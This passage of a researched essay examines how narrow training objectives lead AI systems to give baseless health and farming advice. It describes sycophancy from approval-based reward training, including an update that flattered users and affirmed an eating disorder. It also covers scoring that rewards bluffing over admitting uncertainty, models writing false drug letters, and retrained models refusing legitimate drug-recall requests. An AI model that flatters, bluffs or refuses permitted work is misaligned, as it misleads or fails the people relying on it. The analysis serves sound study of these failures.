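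The Access category is itself a proxy, because it describes a drug's general tendency to promote resistance, which may differ from its effect in a particular hospital. Heavy use of any one Access drug will also breed resistance to that drug, and the algorithm relied mostly on nitrofurantoin for less severely ill patients. A health service could find out whether such a tool slows resistance only by using it for years and testing the bacteria of people who had never taken the drugs it recommended.

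## How training for approval produces baseless health advice

Howard and colleagues could check their antibiotic algorithm against laboratory tests of the bacteria, but most health advice from a chatbot has no such check. Developers can't follow millions of users to find out who recovered, so they train a chatbot partly on whether people like its answers. Approval is a sensible proxy for accuracy up to a point, since people usually prefer correct answers to wrong ones. But they also like answers that agree with them and sound certain, so the chatbot learns to give those too.

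### From a slight preference to a firm habit

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning. In the usual method, people pick the better of two answers, many times over. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices and scores each new answer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly.

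Someone comparing two answers about an unfamiliar illness can see which is friendlier and more fluent, but often can't tell which is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model inherits this bias. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). The result is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that training was the likely cause.

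Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters see two equally accurate answers and choose the one that agrees with the patient 60% of the time. A standard reward model assumes that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

so it learns to score the agreeable answer about 0.41 higher. Training usually balances this reward against a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model. The best policy under that balance multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a model that used to give each answer half the time will now give the agreeable one 98% of the time, although 40% of the ratings went the other way.

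If raters notice that an agreeable answer is wrong, they will mark it down, and the correct answer will earn a higher reward. The danger is therefore greatest when people can't judge whether an answer is correct, as patients asking for advice usually can't.

Agreement can do harm even when every statement is accurate. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. A good therapist would help the patient disprove the fear, but a sycophantic chatbot may make it seem reasonable by listing unlikely ways the infection could have happened and offering reassurance.

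### No marks for "I don't know"

Test scores are another proxy that developers try to raise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring teaches models to bluff. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. Kalai and colleagues show that, after the first stage of training, the share of such facts a model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The same probably applies to rare side effects and the opening hours of small clinics.

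A model could still answer "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than not answering. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score it below a fair answer with invented details.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction $t$ confident, and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

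$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of giving the right dose of a drug. Over 100 such questions, guessing earns 30 points under the usual scoring. With $t$ at 0.9, each mistake costs nine points, and guessing loses 600.

The model makes the error because it lacks the information, and its training objective doesn't reward it for expressing uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty seems possible, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers are right. Letting the model search the web helps, but Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing.

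Their argument is about what a model should do to maximise its score. It doesn't measure how much of today's bad health advice comes from how tests are scored, and that share could be small.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

The clearest case of approval training going wrong in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

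A user pretending to have an eating disorder told ChatGPT about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In Pan and colleagues' terms, the proxy had the wrong weights.

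A thumbs-up also records only how an answer feels at the time, and a person with an eating disorder may like an answer that harms them over the following month. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But those users' ratings measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so they were unlikely to reveal its flaw. No test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well.

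OpenAI has since said that this was "the wrong call" and that it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat poor results as a reason to block a launch. The training objective is the best explanation for the failure, because the company's written rules already prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model with different goals from the ones it wanted. The contribution of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is less certain, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

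### Asking for a warning about Tylenol

Withdrawing one update did not remove the underlying tendency. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When helpfulness backfires* with requests that made no sense. For 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, they asked five language models to write a persuasive letter saying that one version had new side effects and that people should take the other. The letter would be false, since both names refer to the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that all five models could match the names almost perfectly.

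The researchers then repeated the requests with hints that the model could refuse and that it should first recall what it knew about the drugs. The table gives the number of refusals out of 50 for four of the models.

| Model | No hints | Both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |

The fifth and smallest model, Llama 3 8B, refused three times without hints. With both hints, it refused much more often but usually didn't give the right reason.

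The hints added no facts about any particular drug, so missing knowledge can't explain these results. The models had learned to put doing what the user asked ahead of what they could recall. Chen and colleagues call this sycophancy, but obedience may be a better description, since the models were told to write a letter, and a user might want such a letter as an example of misinformation. Chen and colleagues discuss the more worrying case, a patient who innocently asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, but did not make it their main test.

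After further training on 300 examples, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 false requests about cancer drugs it had not trained on, up from 12. It also refused 5 of 20 legitimate requests, such as passing on a real safety recall, and the retrained Llama 3 8B refused 8 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. But refusing to pass on a drug recall could still cause harm, even with an explanation.

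All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the models people use now. But the figures do show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still give baseless advice.

### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that can connect to a user's medical records. The next month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai published a safety evaluation of it, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent one. They wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine and varied each in 16 ways, which gave 960 responses. Three doctors had independently judged how urgent each case was.

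ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent cases but badly on the most and least urgent ones. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a review for American family doctors, reports that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

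ChatGPT Health was sometimes too reassuring and sometimes too cautious, with its answers pulled towards the middle. This looks more like weak clinical judgement than a bad objective, because a tool that had mainly learned to please would probably reassure everyone, and one that had mainly learned to avoid blame would send everyone to hospital. Medical Economics notes that the explanations sometimes recognised the warning signs while the advice was still to wait, so missing facts don't explain every error. The study tested only the finished product, so it can't establish the cause. Written cases also leave out the follow-up questions that a real user could answer.

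Other tests suggest that such judgements are unstable. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that, in basic cases, most of the language models it tested matched doctors in judging whether a patient could manage at home or needed a visit. But superficial changes to how the patient described the problem often made the models' advice worse. Errors that depend on wording suggest limited capability more than a bad objective.

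OpenAI is still responsible for releasing the tool before anyone outside the company had tested it. Better triage would fix the fault, but until then people with less obvious emergencies are relying on the tool.

### Google's AI Overviews

Many people get AI health advice without choosing to, because Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some were misleading. One included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. Another summary listed normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for the patient's age or sex.

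Google disputed the findings. It said many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, the overviews linked to reputable sources, and the "vast majority" of them are factual and helpful (Search Engine Journal). It also removed the overviews for two searches about liver tests (Gizmodo, 2026).

A few bad examples can't show how common the problem is. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions from the HealthBench test in September 2026. Doctors had written lists for the test of what a good answer should include and avoid, and a language model graded Google's overviews against these lists.

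Overviews gave suitably urgent advice for 94.9% of emergencies, and 93.4% passed a general check for factual errors. But for 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim, which is at least 13% of all overviews. The overviews also earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness.

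Google attaches links to its overviews, but these offer less assurance than they seem to. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only about 57% of the statements citing them. For example, one overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised. Overviews without citations were about as accurate as those with them. The researchers suggest that the model may write mostly from what it learned in training, or even find the links afterwards, but they couldn't test this.

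Google's decision to answer nearly everything probably explains more of this than sycophancy does. An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions, including many for which it cited no source. Most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, as one would expect from summaries averaging 283 words. A narrow objective may still contribute, because admitting that the evidence is thin does little to further the product's aim of giving everyone a quick, clear answer. Google could show ordinary results instead of an overview, as it did for the liver tests.

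Any judgement of the overviews also depends on what people would have learned without them. Agnoli and colleagues found that ordinary results came from slightly more credible pages, but they did not grade the advice on those pages. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. Medical safeguards appeared in only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets, Google's older quick answers. In Australia, *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* compared people using Microsoft's AI search tool with people using Google's web search. The AI group did better on two of eight tasks about finding health services, with no clear difference on the other six.

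### Chatbots with official backing

People may trust a chatbot more if it comes from a health organisation. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after it advised users to count calories and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder.

Tessa began as a program with scripted answers, which researchers had tested in a trial. The company that ran it later added a feature that could generate new text. The company said its contract covered the change, while the charity said nobody had told it about the change. This was a failure of deployment, since people were using a different product from the one tested in the trial.

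At least one official chatbot has given unfounded information. In April 2024, the World Health Organization launched Sarah, an AI health promoter that used an OpenAI model. Bloomberg found that Sarah described the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab as still in trials, although the United States had approved it the year before. The model's training data ended before the drug's approval, which explains the error.

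Sarah also once listed clinics in San Francisco that did not exist. The model again lacked the facts. It could have declined to answer, but the scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe does not reward a model for doing so. The WHO warned on its website that the answers might be inaccurate, but such a warning is little use to somebody looking for a clinic.

### Leaving too much out

Making chatbots more cautious in response to these cases can create another narrow goal. A model that learns only to avoid wrong advice can meet that goal by saying very little. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from what they said and harm from what they left out. The table shows the average scores for four of them.

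| Model | Harm from omission | Harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |

Before the test, the researchers ranked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus as having the most safety training. These two gave the least harmful advice, but their omissions scored much higher for harm than their advice did. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 left out far more than either. The comparison between models also needs some care, because Claude Opus did the grading and received the best score for omissions.

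Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the harm from withholding advice more directly. They used 100 cases based on real questions from family doctors to specialists, and 29 doctors helped to judge the possible actions. Depending on the system, following an AI's recommendations exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model tested.

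A chatbot that refuses to answer isn't automatically safe. Wu and colleagues tested models available up to mid-2026 and found that the safest group was specialist medical tools that look up evidence before answering. They graded strictly, counting a step as missing if the AI only implied it, and many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up.

Answers from consumer chatbots also vary a lot in quality. Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic" in a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and to a much newer version in 2026. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%. The increase could be due to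 chance, but no answer that was accurate in 2024 had got worse. Four answers that were inaccurate in 2024 were still misleading.

### An AI that looks for the doctor's mistakes

The best evidence that a language model can improve care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult reads their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible danger. The clinician must look at the warning before continuing, but can then ignore it.

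*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Seven of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose model the tool used. The reviewers saw only the written records, so better notes could have made the care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

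*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes at the same chain. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

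The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, though it doesn't rule out a modest one. Reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly, and they linked no serious harm to the tool. Some patients may well have benefited. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

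AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, the same family of models that wrote false drug letters for Chen and colleagues and flattered ChatGPT's users. Deployment probably explains much of the difference in results. Penda's instructions tell the model to look for mistakes, so disagreeing with the clinician is part of its task. They also include Kenyan guidelines, which supply some of the local knowledge it might lack. A trained person reads the warning before it affects a patient. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

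Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of that advice, and the experts thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. This may be one reason patients gained so little. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they gave 101 American doctors access to GPT-5.4. The doctors wrote better treatment plans with it, but left out many of its good suggestions and still scored below the best models working alone.

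Agweyu and colleagues could look for harm because they followed each patient for two weeks. Nobody follows up people who ask a chatbot at home. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) points out that when AI advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the company's platform and users have no way to report it. Researchers testing consumer tools can therefore estimate how often the advice is bad, but not how many people follow it or what happens to them.

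## Baseless farming advice and what it costs

Harm from a chatbot's farming advice is easier to see than harm from its medical advice, which usually leaves no public record. In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in eastern China, followed an AI app's recipe for spraying 150 mu (10 hectares) of sesame. The seedlings began to die the next day. The estimated loss is 150,000 yuan, a little over $20,000.

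### The sesame field in Chuzhou

The earliest account appears to be *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), dated August 1, which the Guangdong newspaper 新快报 reprinted from the Chinese outlet Litchi News. The reporter read Wu's conversation with the app, which on July 10 had produced a "full plan" for controlling weeds and insects by drone with two weedkillers and two insecticides. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* gives their English names as haloxyfop-P, fomesafen, thiamethoxam and an emamectin compound.

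Fomesafen was the problem because it kills broadleaved weeds in soybean fields and sesame is also broadleaved, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* notes. A farm technician told Litchi News that some other crops can survive fomesafen, but only if the farmer aims it at the weeds. Wu's drone sprayed the whole field, and the sesame died faster than the weeds.

Several details are unconfirmed. Litchi News did not name the app. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) says it was Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot, but the other main reports don't name it. None of the main reports gives the dose or mentions a laboratory test. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) says technicians inspected the field, but in the original story they only explain what fomesafen does. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026),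 an AI-written entry in an incident database, gives the area as 150 acres instead of 150 mu, which makes it about six times too large.

It is also unclear why the app recommended fomesafen. Its customer service said the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the web. They promised to look for the source of the error. Wu's requests may have contributed. According to 愛傳媒's *全都問、全部信 陸農夫照著AI噴農藥 150畝芝麻枯死* (2026), he asked first about weeds in rice, then about sesame, and then for a complete plan suited to a drone.

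There may have been no good plan of that kind. In *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024) surveyed Chinese sesame fields and found 86 species of weed, a serious shortage of suitable herbicides and widespread trouble with broadleaved weeds. A chatbot that has learned to give people the complete answer they ask for would probably not tell them that no good plan exists.

When Wu later asked the app what had gone wrong, it named fomesafen. It probably had access to this information when it wrote the plan, although explaining why a crop died is much easier than predicting the damage. A system that knew more about pesticides would have prevented the loss, so the cause looks more like a fault than a bad objective. Nobody outside the company can say how much a trained habit of pleasing users contributed.

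The damage may extend to the next crop. 黑龙江省农业农村厅's *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, official guidance for Heilongjiang in China's far north, tells farmers not to plant maize, rice, potatoes or vegetables within a year of a heavy dose of fomesafen. Residues probably fade faster in Chuzhou, where it is warmer. But a farmer who used too much fomesafen on soybeans could have a good harvest and discover the mistake only when the next year's maize failed.

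### Why a year of good answers proved little

Wu had used the app for more than a year. He told Litchi News that he only half believed it at first, but its answers about when to spray and fertilise seemed sound, and in time he followed its advice completely.

A run of good answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. After $n$ answers with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 3% after 100 answers. If an error would destroy a crop worth 150,000 yuan, a 3% error rate means an expected loss of 4,500 yuan per spraying plan, far more than the cost of calling 12316, Anhui's public farm advice line. Even if only one plan in 1,000 would destroy the crop, calling about every plan would save an average of 150 yuan per plan, provided the calls caught the errors.

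This also assumes Wu could tell which of the earlier answers were correct. If the app had told him to fertilise a week late, or to use a fifth more fertiliser than the crop needed, nothing would have died and he would have counted the answer as a success. His experience came mostly from questions where a bad answer does little visible harm, so it gave him very little evidence about how the app would handle a question where a bad answer kills the crop.

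The app showed a warning, in small type at the top of the conversation, that its answers might be wrong and needed checking. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that a reminder in the plan itself would have saved his sesame. He may be right, but people soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer. Showing warnings only on the few answers that could destroy a crop would probably work better.

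It is unclear whether anyone else will share the loss. A lawyer quoted by 愛傳媒 said that liability could depend on how prominent the app's warning was, whether the herbicide's seller explained its proper use, and whether Wu read the label. When the story broke, the company had recorded his loss but had not offered to pay for it.

### Slow results and local answers

Most bad farm advice lowers the yield by a few per cent, a loss that is easy to mistake for the effect of the weather. Suppose a fertiliser plan lowers the harvest by 5%, and harvests normally vary by 20% from year to year (one standard deviation). A farmer who compared years with the plan to years without it would need roughly 130 of each to be reasonably sure of the difference. Dividing the field into strips and using the plan on only half of them in the same season works much better, because all the strips get the same weather.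 If yields vary by 5% between strips treated the same way, eight strips of each kind are enough. But this takes planning, and the farmer still has to wait until harvest for the result.

The right advice also depends on the place. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, describe advice that is sound in one region and disastrous in another because the soil, climate or law is different. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, give the example of rice, which has different pests in the Indian state of Bihar than in western Kenya. The authorities in the two places also approve different products.

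*Challenges and strategies for harnessing large language models in plant protection* lists local knowledge that general language models may lack, such as which products are registered, which crops a pest or chemical is likely to harm, and how bad an infestation must be before spraying is worthwhile. An app that combines public web pages can therefore give a farmer advice that is correct for another place but wrong for their own.

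### How language models score on farming questions

Researchers have worried about chatbots' farming advice since shortly after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 *Nature Food* published *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, by Asaf Tzachor, who had led the earlier warning about narrow optimisation on farms, and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT's advice for cassava growers in Nigeria. *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024) reports that ChatGPT recommended herbicides at a time that would have damaged the crop, and gave vague advice about pesticides for the fall armyworm, a maize pest. The versions they used, 3.5 and 4.0, are long out of date.

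Chatbots can still be better than the help farmers already get. *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers’ questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation* (Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito, 2024) compared answers from ChatGPT and six local extension agents, whose job is to advise farmers, to 32 questions from Nigerian rice farmers. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78% of cases. ChatGPT did worst on planting time, seed rate, and the amount and timing of fertiliser, all of which depend heavily on location.

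Exam scores overstate how well language models advise farmers. *Large language models can help boost food production* reports a score of 93% on questions from the certification exam for American crop advisers. Singh and colleagues at the non-profit Digital Green set a harder test with 1,197 questions from farmers in Bihar. Agronomists had corrected answers to these questions, and the researchers split each corrected answer into single facts, such as how much urea to apply and on which day. There were about nine facts per answer on average.

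In the table, recall is the share of the experts' facts that a model's answer included, and precision is the share of the model's facts that matched the experts'.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Relevance to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.6% | 62.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 18.7% | 27.1% | 50.2% |
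| GPT-4o, trained on experts' facts | 51.1% | 52.2% | 88.8% |

GPT-4o's answers were nearly always relevant, but they left out about 70% of what the agronomists thought the farmer should know. Llama 3 8B was very precise because its answers contained very little. Kimi K2, one of the newer models tested, did badly, though Singh and colleagues suggest that their prompt may not have suited it. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the test is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often they make them now.

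Timing was a weak point even after training. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did best on irrigation, which has standard rules, and worst on harvest timing, especially for vegetables. On 200 questions about pesticides, untrained models contradicted the experts about six times and the full trained system about three times, too few to show a real difference. Doses more than double the recommended amount appeared at most twice in any version.

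*AgriEval* (2025) tests AI models on 29 subjects in Chinese farming. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters averaged only 34%. This is discouraging for remote areas, because models of this size are the most likely to run on a farmer's phone without an internet connection.

### A good score and a dead crop

Nearly all of these tests compare one text with another. *AgriGPT* (2025), for instance, includes 12,780 test items that software expanded from experts' examples. *Agri-SCHOLAR* reviews several such tests and advice systems and criticises all of them for not checking whether the crop could survive the recommendation.

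Nobody has faulted three of the four chemicals in Wu's plan, so a test that counted correct items might have given it 75%. Text scores average over the facts in an answer, but a crop needs every important one to be right. If an answer contains nine facts and each has an independent 98% chance of being correct, about 17% of answers will contain at least one error. How much that matters depends on which fact is wrong. A more useful score would be the expected loss,

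$$\sum_i p_i L_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that fact $i$ is wrong and $L_i$ is what the farmer would lose as a result. A slightly wrong row spacing would add almost nothing to this sum, while the wrong weedkiller could add the value of the whole crop.

The choice of reference text can change which model scores higher. When Singh and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on the experts' facts, its combined score for recall and precision rose from 37.2% to 51.8%, and agronomists preferred its answers in 203 of 308 comparisons. But its score fell from 0.72 to 0.68 on a standard test that checks claims against Wikipedia. A developer who relied on the Wikipedia test would have kept the model the agronomists liked less.

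The agronomists' answers are also a proxy for what would happen in the field. Crop simulators are a closer proxy, but they mainly model water, nutrients and growth, so they would probably have missed the damage from fomesafen. A simple list of approved products might have caught it. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a system designed for Ghana, checks each draft answer against registered pesticide ingredients and the crop's growth stage, then sends it to an agronomist. The test protocol in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) includes checking whether a model refuses high-risk questions.

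### What advisory services count

Digital Green's service, Farmer.Chat, has handled over 1.5 million queries in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Its reviewers rate answers for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance, and Singh and colleagues also score how well a model maintains a warm, conversational style. These are sensible criteria for an adviser, but they don't measure what happened on the farm.

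India's government launched a chatbot called Kisan e-Mitra in 2023, at first to answer questions about an income-support scheme for farmers. The agriculture ministry reports its use as a number of queries, more than 20,000 a day. A farmer who asks why a payment is late needs only a correct answer, so counting answers is reasonable if someone checks a sample of them. Counting answers is a much worse measure for crop advice, which the government wants to provide through Bharat-VISTAAR, an AI assistant it announced in February 2026. Experts at about 130 Indian weather and farming units already provide a slower alternative, writing advisories for each district twice a week.

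Usage figures are some evidence of whether a service gives good advice, because people tend to abandon one that keeps failing them. But farmers can't recognise most bad advice, so they may be slow to leave. Wu consulted his app about everything for over a year, which would make him an ideal user by any measure of retention, and his question about why the sesame had died counted as another query.

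Most trials that measured harvests tested older phone services. In 2019 Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined the results of several such trials in sub-Saharan Africa and India. They found that advice by mobile phone raised yields by about 4% and the odds of using recommended inputs by 22%. Those services mostly sent messages that experts had prepared, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that writes its own.

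The 4% figure is still a useful benchmark. If a chatbot raised yields by 4% on most farms but destroyed one crop in 25, it would have roughly no overall benefit. A user satisfaction survey could easily miss this, since 24 out of 25 users would have done well.

Comparable trials of farm chatbots still seem to be lacking. *Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers* cites a study of a chatbot deployed in several countries. The study found that the chatbot made advice easier to get, but that its effectiveness depended on trusted local support.

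### Advice from companies that sell the inputs

Some companies that offer AI advice also sell products the advice may recommend. *Large language models can help boost food production* reports that Bayer, which makes seeds and pesticides, has an assistant that answers questions about farm management and Bayer's own products. A seller profits from a spray even if the crop didn't need it, and the farmer will seldom find out. This gives sellers an incentive to recommend too much, but there seems to be no documented case of a seller's chatbot recommending more pesticide or fertiliser than an independent one would.

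Some evidence about human advisers comes from a 2021 study by David Wuepper and colleagues of Swiss fruit growers dealing with an invasive fly. Growers with private advisers, who often have ties to pesticide sales, were roughly 9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides, while those with public advisers were roughly 9% more likely to use preventive measures. Part of the difference could be because growers who prefer to spray choose private advisers. In 2021 France banned pesticide sellers from advising on pesticide use because of the conflict of interest, but a law passed in 2025 relaxed the ban.

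Sellers also have a reason to give good advice, since a dealer whose customer loses a crop will probably lose the customer. The pesticide dealers near Wu's farm knew that fomesafen must not go on sesame, and he might have saved his crop by asking one of them. (The reports don't include who sold him the herbicide, or whether the seller asked what it was for.) But this incentive mainly protects farmers from disasters they can see. A dealer who recommends one unnecessary spray will usually keep the customer, and so would a dealer whose chatbot did the same. Researchers could test for such advice cheaply by describing fields that need no treatment to sellers' chatbots and independent ones, and counting how often each recommends a purchase.

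## Ways to widen or restrain the goal, and how well they work

If such a test found that a seller's chatbot recommends sprays its customers don't need, the company could subtract a penalty from the chatbot's reward for each spray it recommends, or cap the number it may recommend in a season. It could also keep the advice close to what independent agronomists already give, ask those agronomists to correct the reward as problems appear, or have a second program flag unusual advice. Each remedy fails if nobody has the knowledge it depends on.

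### Adding the missing term

To put a missing harm into the objective, a designer has to name it, measure it and give it a price.

A charge for harm to others can be quite inaccurate and still work, but one that is far too low may change nothing. In the earlier example of 100 farms on one aquifer, an extra round of irrigation earns a farm $100, costs that farm $2 and costs the other 99 farms $198 in total. If the developer adds a $50 charge for the neighbours' losses, the farm still gains $48 by pumping, so the program still recommends it. Any charge above $98 would stop this use of water. With the $50 charge, the developer could truthfully claim that the objective covers groundwater, even though the charge does not change this decision.

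At present the designer usually decides how much weight the program gives to wider harm. The farmer who buys the program has a reason to prefer a low weight, and nobody asks the neighbours. A government could instead tax nitrogen or water. Even a program trained only on profit would respond to the tax, and so would farmers who use no AI. But the tax might have to be heavy. In the earlier fertiliser example, doubling the price of nitrogen lowered the most profitable dose only from 175 kg to 150 kg. For antibiotics, Howard and colleagues based their weights on rankings by 49 clinicians. This is better than inventing the weights, but it leaves out the views of patients who will later catch resistant bacteria.

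Measuring a harm is often harder than pricing it, because a program gains no reward from paying for information that its objective doesn't use. *To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025) trained programs to fertilise simulated Dutch wheat and let them choose each week what to measure. The reward counted only yield and costs. When measuring was free, the program checked soil nitrogen about 27 times a year. When a soil test cost the equivalent of 20 kg of wheat, it checked about once every three years and relied on cheaper readings of leaf area and soil moisture. That was sensible for growing wheat, but it would leave no record of the nitrogen that might leach. If the public wants that record, someone will probably have to pay for it separately.

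Designers can't include a harm in the goal if they haven't thought of it. In 1994, no designer could have included the effect of diclofenac, a cattle painkiller, on vultures. Testing can uncover some unknown harms. In 2006, researchers gave vultures meloxicam, the main substitute for diclofenac, and found it safe. But someone first has to suspect which animals to test.

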